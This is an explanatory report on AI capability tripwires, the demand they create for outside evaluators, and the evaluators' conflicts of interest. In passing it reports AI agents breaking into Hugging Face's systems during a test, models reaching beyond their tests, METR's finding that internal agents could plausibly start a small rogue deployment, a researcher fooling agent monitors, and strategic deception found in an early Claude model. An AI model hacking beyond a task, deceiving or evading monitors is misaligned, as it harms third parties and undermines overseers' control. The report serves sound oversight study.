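# Capability Tripwires, the Demand for AI Evaluation, and Evaluators' Conflicts of Interest

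## What is a capability tripwire, and why does it depend on a test?

A capability tripwire is a stated ability that, once an AI model shows it, obliges the developer to respond in a specified way: by halting training, adding safeguards or holding back a release. Tripwires concern abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, have each published a safety policy that contains tripwires. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A "threshold regime" is any company policy, law or agreement that attaches duties to tripwires.

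Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Models acquire their abilities in training, from very large amounts of data, and developers often discover those abilities only by trying the model. A tripwire therefore needs a test and a person to declare from the result whether the model has reached the threshold. Until someone has run the test and made that declaration, the rule has no effect, however strict its wording.

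### The five parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire specifies:

1. the feared ability
2. the test that stands in for it
3. the trigger level, meaning the result at which the developer must act
4. the required response
5. the person who decides that the model met the trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all five for biological weapons, and judgement enters at each of them.

OpenAI defines two levels of the feared ability. A model reaches "High" if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the same person could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle of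 a biological threat through connected equipment without human involvement. Someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and who counts as a novice, and companies differ. To meet the comparable threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model must significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for "low to medium resourced actors", defined by the additional harm expected. The same model could plausibly cross one company's threshold but not another's.

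No developer can test the feared ability directly, since that would mean having novices build weapons, so OpenAI uses substitutes. In automated tests, it asks the model for sensitive information across five stages of making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. OpenAI can also commission "deep dives", such as expert probing or studies in a wet laboratory. Interpreting the results requires judging whether good written answers predict what a beginner could do in a laboratory. The results also depend on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and still regards any single round of testing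 as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The need for a test also shapes which dangers get a tripwire. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can build or adopt an evaluation for it. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lesser "research" category, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, so the lack of a firm tripwire for them reflects the limits of what it can measure.

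To define the trigger level, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on the automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. The framework gives no figures for them. A high score alone does not establish that a model has reached either level, because the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Developers test at intervals and models improve in between, so it is prudent to set the trigger some way below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer. The company replaced it with a looser requirement in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to set a precise buffer.

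A trigger can also be too vague to test or come too late to help. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes both criticisms of another tripwire in the same framework. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The critique estimates that about three years of effective progress could accumulate before that sign appeared, and OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" in a measurable way. OpenAI does list an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which partly addresses the lateness but does little about the vagueness.

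At High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outside release. At Critical, it must halt. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. What counts as sufficient is again a matter of judgement.

The last step is to decide what to do about the test results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision. Outside evaluators may test a model "when available and feasible", but they have no vote. Anthropic leaves the decision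 to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Google DeepMind assigns it to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, a criticism that seems to apply nearly as well to OpenAI and Anthropic.

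Events in July 2026 showed how much can depend on this last part. During a hacking test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several safety experts said that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed into Critical. But only OpenAI's own assessment had consequences under the framework, and the company had assessed its models up to then as High, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed two weeks later.

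### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It credited the approach to ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and soon afterwards became an independent nonprofit called METR. A week later, the group described the basic components of such a policy, and why it found them promising, in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policies*. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to the version list on its *Frontier Safety* page.

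Days later, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed a voluntary agreement called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if the developer could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Much of the vocabulary of capability tripwires comes from two papers Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024) stated the general rule that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. Karnofsky argued that such commitments prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology before the risks arrive. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities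 for AI* (December 2024) proposed capabilities that could trigger these commitments, including the ability to give expert-level advice on chemical and biological weapons.

### What the policies now require

Anthropic's current text is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, of 17 April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in its April 2025 framework. It had said in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 18 November it published safeguards for research, internal use and external release, including training environments cut off from the internet and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表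 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

#### Duties to halt training

OpenAI's tripwire is the plainest. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of three tracked areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement), OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development may then continue under safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The 2025 document contains no Critical standard, so the length of any halt depends on how quickly the company writes one.

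OpenAI has since applied the rule once, to a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability and paused those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while other work on the model continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally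 designated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

The tripwire did delay OpenAI's work, though the "halt" was a set of selective pauses, most of which had ended by the time of the formal designation. It is hard to say how much of the delay the tripwire caused, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI gave both the break-in and the tripwire as reasons for slowing down.

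Anthropic has moved furthest from a duty to halt. Its first policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now makes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

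An appendix still contains a duty to delay: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The duty applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic must also have either clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every rival that has one, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If a rival is close behind and careless, neither condition holds. That seems the most likely situation in a race, and in it Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Crossing a biological weapons threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training.

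Google DeepMind has no express instruction to halt. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must find that deployment safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. A separate security condition applies to continued development. Google DeepMind can meet it by reaching the recommended security level or by otherwise judging that "the level of security applied is adequate".

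These details matter when reading summary counts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight company policies with conditions for halting development plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies.

#### Duties to add safeguards or delay release

The commitments here are firmer. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind releases it only after an internal body has considered a risk assessment and a "safety case" (a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough) and found the remaining risk acceptable.

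For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic must "maintain or improve on" a package of protections it calls ASL-3. The package includes classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. If a model could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It must also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but this requirement does not prevent it from releasing them.

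All three companies can take their rivals' actions into account. Google DeepMind may reason that releasing its model adds little risk because another company's similar model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than that developer. At Anthropic, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

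### Tripwires and default prohibition

The main alternative to a tripwire is default prohibition, a rule that forbids advanced training until someone has shown it to be safe. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for such a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The two rules can rest on the same experiments and still lead to opposite decisions whenever the evidence is missing or ambiguous, because a tripwire allows training to continue unless a test shows danger, while a prohibition stops it unless the developer shows safety. The risk with a tripwire is that it lets through dangerous models that the test missed. A prohibition may instead hold back safe models, perhaps for a very long time, since there is no agreed method of proving that a model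 is safe.

The test result therefore determines whether a tripwire imposes a duty. Suppose a model could help a novice obtain a weapon, but the testers prompted it badly and it scored below the trigger. No duty arises, and outsiders can't tell the model from a harmless one. The same is true if nobody runs the test. A positive result, on the other hand, can make the developer lose weeks of training or delay a product, and under the company policies the developer also chooses the test and interprets the score.

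Developers have sometimes moved partway towards requiring proof that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but from October 2024 it required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the company's thresholds. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model did. Such a rule protects against weak tests only if the developer, when in doubt, treats the model as having crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by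 the model as an additional precaution.

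## How did tripwires create demand for AI evaluators, and who are they?

A tripwire requires a test but not an outside tester, and developers do most of the testing themselves. Their safety policies are a better explanation for the amount of testing now done than for the existence of independent evaluators. Demand for outside evaluators has also come from governments, donors and, in 2026, a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments.

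### Company policies

Company policies encourage outside testing but rarely require it. OpenAI's promise to use outside evaluators "when available and feasible" is typical. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that many other developers state in their frameworks that they use third-party evaluations where appropriate, which leaves each developer to decide when that is.

A policy directly creates work for the developer's own staff, who must test each major new model against the thresholds. Outside evaluators get work if the company lacks some expertise, wants a second opinion or needs other people to believe the result.

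The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, says its members want outside assessors to serve three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun tests with the same prompts and scoring to find mistakes in the original run, or change the wording slightly to see whether the score changes. Other assessors examine whether a test measures the right thing. A test of pathogen knowledge, for example, might measure general microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. An assessor can also check whether the results support the safety conclusion, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

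To make their findings more robust, assessors test the model with their own methods, including techniques that malicious users might use to get around its safeguards. If different methods lead to the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on the developer's choices.

Supplementation is closer to ordinary contracting. The assessor designs a test in a field the developer doesn't know well, or provides extra staff during a busy period. The Forum says this work is "less about evaluating claims" about a model's safety. An outside assessor named in a system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards) may therefore have checked the developer's conclusions or only helped to reach them.

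The Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold. Its example is a model that falls just below a threshold for autonomous AI research, where repeating the developer's tests would help confirm the result. For models far from any threshold, it thinks targeted confirmation may be enough. The clearest link between tripwires and the demand for outside evaluators is that as models get closer to the thresholds, more results are close calls and a second opinion is more useful. But this is the buyers' account, in which outside assessments complement the developer's internal process and "do not replace" it, and the developer chooses when to commission them and how deep they go.

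### Legal duties

The European Union comes nearest to requiring outside tests of what models can do. Its AI Act obliges companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to its own staff. The company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, since the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

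California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that sets out their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess that risk. When they release a model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, but the audit covers compliance with the law and need not include new model tests.

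These laws directly create little work for outsiders, but they turn companies' voluntary tripwires into public statements that companies must make and can be held to. This gives companies more reason to make sure they can defend their test results.

### The September 2026 proposals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different role for outsiders, in which each leading AI developer would give a team of evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. These "embedded evaluators" would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. This was the first of three steps in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The other two were for companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards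 and limits on the pace of progress, and for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require its rivals to accept them too. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Without embedded evaluators, nobody outside a company could verify that it was keeping a promise to slow down.

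Amodei gave two reasons for acting in 2026: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Both involve abilities that companies' tripwires cover, but Amodei was worried about how companies were training and running their models, and did not base the argument on any model having crossed a threshold. Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trains or runs it.

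Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave another reason the following month. Some information relevant to the company's safety decisions is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it can't be published. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

Dave Karpf objected to the whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to "police and regulate itself". He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal. Amodei's call for governments to require embedded evaluators only partly answers this objection, because a company that builds the first working version of a scheme strongly influences what regulators later copy.

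Two weeks after the essay appeared, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
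2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball described the result as a "self-regulatory framework" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

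Still, the accord created more definite demand for outsiders than any company's tripwires had. In early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor hired on time may spend its first month with no agreed standard to audit against.

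The accord's outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, which is a different job from evaluating dangerous capabilities. Capability monitoring belongs to the first layer, which is internal. The auditor's job brings in a different kind of supplier, such as Schellman, a firm that already sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Its chief executive, Avani Desai, discussed who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion piece about what its headline called a "giant loophole" in the accord. A firm like Schellman would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but somebody does have to decide who is qualified.

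In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved from voluntary steps to proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the field as a whole. It also credited the accord with advocating "similar steps", though none of the accord's four layers calls for an evaluator to work inside the company.

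### The evaluators

The best-known third-party evaluators are young, and many began as nonprofits. Of them, only Faculty existed before the current wave of concern about AI properly started.

| Evaluator | What it mainly tests | Began | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How well AI agents work alone, and whether developers could lose control of them | 2022, as ARC Evals | Nonprofit |
| Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage and "scheming" | 2023 | Began as a nonprofit project |
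| SecureBio | Help with biological weapons | Early 2020s | Nonprofit |
| Irregular | Hacking ability and security | 2023, as Pattern Labs | Company |
| Transluce | Model behaviour, partly by examining models' internal workings | 2024 | Nonprofit |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings | 2024 | Public benefit corporation |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to attack, and misbehaviour by agents | 2024 | Company |
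| Faculty | Misuse risks and safeguards, alongside general AI consulting | 2014 | Company, part of Accenture |

METR is probably the most influential evaluator, though it is small. Its website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, plus its leadership and policy teams. Accenture, by comparison, employs more than 700,000 people. METR's early work measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would catch them.

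METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows the change of emphasis. For it, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read an AI model's reasoning.

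METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR could not have reached these conclusions from a single capability score, because they concern whole companies, including their models, monitoring and staff's ability to respond.

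Apollo Research, in London, tests for scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 assessments for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, but it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

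SecureBio specialises in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity, so they fit company tripwires more closely. Transluce and Goodfire try to understand a model partly by studying what happens inside it, which may become important if models learn to behave differently during tests. Gray Swan grew out of Carnegie Mellon University research on ways to defeat models' safeguards. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a London AI company, in January 2026, and now works with Anthropic on embedded evaluation.

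Apart from Accenture, the evaluators are small organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes specialised auditing as a nascent field and places all of the main organisations it counted in the United States and the United Kingdom. The paper suggests that this concentration may reflect a lack of evaluators elsewhere more than a lack of political support, since Shanghai AI Lab's framework also mentions third-party auditing. The evaluators had no body to coordinate on shared standards until they formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025.

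### The safety institutes

Governments also test models, and some of their institutes have more resources than the private evaluators. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023 with £100 million, months before Anthropic published the first tripwire policy. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its job was to test advanced models, do research and inform policy. In 2025 it had around £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

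In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its stated focus became serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its purpose changed less than its new name suggests, because it had tested for weapons and hacking risks from the start. It relies on developers' agreement for access to unreleased models. It also funds work at other organizations, and METR lists it among its supporters.

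The American institute had a much smaller budget and changed direction more sharply. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress provided $10 million for it in 2024, and that August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable national-security risks, assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

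Testing nonetheless grew after that. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), and evaluators from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. That could help with dangers such as nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI has no firm tripwire.

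In August the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of leading models, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. It had no plans to publish the document, and Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework contains its own tripwires or what happens after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the executive order on frontier model testing, arguing against reliance on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

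The EU AI Office buys most of its evaluations from contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with AI safety, under contracts divided by type of risk and worth about €9 million in total. METR holds one on loss of control, which provides a small part of its income. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and studies AI trends, lists technical consultations for the office in 2026. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to develop evaluations: by government, by government with contractors, by third parties with grants, and by the AI companies themselves. Britain, unlike the EU, has relied heavily on its own staff. Governments that test in-house must compete with AI companies for expert staff, while those that hire contractors depend on the same few suppliers the companies use.

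The institutes also coordinate through an international network formed in 2024. It too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Outsiders' share of the testing

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the best available count of who tests leading AI models. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for these models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. It mapped 519 evaluations, 68% of which developers ran internally. Outsiders ran the remaining 166 or so, just over two per system card.

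The same small group of outside organisations did evaluation work for several developers. Some evaluators received money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate. Evaluators' funding came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

Funding can become this concentrated without anyone seeking control. Few donors take an interest in AI risk, and one of them is very large. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, "the biggest funder in the space by far", where "the space" is AI safety in general. Such concentration means that a change of mind at one or two foundations could weaken several evaluators at once, and that evaluators who look independent of each other may depend on the same people.

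The 68% figure needs some care because the map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their importance, since a short automated test and a month of expert work could each add one to the total. System cards would not normally include classified government tests or METR's review of four companies at once. The outsiders' real contribution may be larger than a third, or smaller if many of their tests only supplemented the developer's own. But it is hard to dispute that developers rely mainly on their own tests when they explain in system cards what their models can do.

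### How much of the demand comes from tripwires?

Some demand for AI evaluators predated tripwires. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, six months before any company had a tripwire policy. Britain had its taskforce by then or soon after. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release.

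Evaluators also influenced tripwires. METR, which says it "prototyped" the approach, helped invent the rule that makes evaluations necessary. This need not have been self-interested, since people trying to measure dangerous abilities would naturally ask what a company should do about a bad result. Tripwires gave testing a regular schedule and a consequence, so a test that had been a research project became something a company had to complete before it could release a product.

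It is reasonable to credit tripwires with much of the demand for specialists such as SecureBio and Irregular, which work on dangers for which OpenAI and others have set thresholds. Apollo's 12 assessments for OpenAI are harder to explain this way, because they looked mainly for deception, scheming and sabotage, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has no High or Critical threshold for any of these. OpenAI wanted the information, or wanted to be seen to have it, even though no tripwire depended on it.

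METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of a single model at its release. Company-wide assessments would make sense even if no company had ever published a capability threshold.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 also suggests that tripwires were not the main source of demand, since it weakened its duty to halt in February but gave outsiders more access than before in the autumn. Its revised policy still generated outside work, because it replaced some fixed commitments with regular risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. But that work came from a duty to explain, which a developer can have without any threshold.

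Incidents look like the strongest cause of the surge in demand for evaluators in autumn 2026. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as a main reason for embedded evaluators. The accord includes a line about models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, which Mascellino connects to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models reaching beyond their tests. Hugging Face is now in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work. National security is also a factor, and is the stated reason for CAISI's testing. Tripwires may still have shaped the response to these events. After the break-in, experts could question OpenAI about its Critical threshold, and the company cited that threshold when it slowed work on Astra.

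Some demand for evaluation has little to do with danger. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how investors and other funders use benchmark scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents to decide what to fund. A good score also helps sell a model. Epoch AI developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI, and its clients also include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. A smaller company, Blitzy, bought evaluations of software engineering. This work would continue without tripwires, and it trains people in skills that safety testing also needs.

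Philanthropy also creates demand for evaluators. Donors fund METR because they think the world needs the information, not because they need test results for their own decisions. If they stopped, the companies would still have thresholds, but fewer people independent of the companies would be available to test models against them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that independent evaluation "relies on the goodwill" of a few frontier companies because they control the terms. That seems right about access, though METR, at least, relies on donors' goodwill for money.

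Nobody has counted evaluations by the reason they were requested, so estimating how much demand tripwires created is a matter of judgement. Tripwires probably account for most internal testing for weapons, hacking and AI research capabilities, and most evaluation is internal. They also account for a good share of the work of outside specialists in those fields. They seem to be one of several sources of demand for general evaluators such as METR and Apollo, and probably not the main one since the summer of 2026. Tripwires may also have created some demand indirectly through legislation, since California partly modelled its disclosure duties on company policies.

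### What evaluation would a prohibition still need?

A default ban on advanced training might leave evaluators with less work than tripwires do, depending largely on how the ban could end.

A ban on training more capable models could mean less work for evaluators, because much current testing follows product releases. Apollo's list has an entry for nearly every major OpenAI model over two years. If companies stopped training more capable models, this testing would end, as would disputes over whether each new model had crossed a capability threshold. Enforcing the ban would mainly require finding out who was training what, a job for people who can track chips and inspect data centres. Test results might contribute to the scientific consensus needed to lift the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for, but they could not produce the public support that is also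 required.

However, a prohibition could increase demand for evaluations, because proving that an AI is safe takes more evidence than failing to find danger. Companies in the United States may not sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective, and this rule supports a large clinical trial industry. Similarly, a developer that wanted permission to train a more powerful AI would have a strong reason to pay for better tests than anyone runs today.

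The comparison with drugs is imperfect because regulators and drug companies broadly agree on what a convincing trial looks like, while no such agreement exists for advanced AI. Developers might therefore conclude that no application could succeed, and not submit any. The ban would then produce research into how to measure safety, probably funded by public or charitable money, but few commercial tests.

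Any ban would still require some evaluation. Existing models would stay in use, and better tools and prompts can make a model more capable without further training. Officials would also have to decide which systems the ban covers. They could use computing power as a rough guide without evaluating models, but efficient methods might produce a dangerous model below the limit, and only testing would reveal it. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but one of Amodei's arguments supports evaluating models during a pause. Amodei argues that extra time would have had little use in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and Amodei thinks a year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

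Amodei's own proposal, a speed limit on AI progress, falls between a tripwire and a ban and might need the most measurement. To enforce it, somebody would have to measure how fast capabilities are improving inside each company, including in unreleased models. A single finding that a model is below some threshold would not be enough.

Evaluators have a stake in this choice. Those paid to test new models would lose work under a ban with no route to approval and could gain a great deal under a ban with one. A nonprofit funded by donations has less to lose in fees, though its staff still have careers in the field. Developers would face much the same temptation as under a tripwire. A company that needs a test to show that its model is safe benefits from a low score on dangerous abilities, just as it does when a high score would stop its training. Drug companies pay for most of the trials of their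 own products, so regulators have had to write detailed rules about how to design and report those trials.

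## How do testers find the most a model can do?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. A tripwire requires testers to tell these apart, since the people it guards against could spend months trying better prompts and software than the testers had. The developer therefore needs to estimate the most the model can do. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through prompts, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's best achievable performance and its measured performance.

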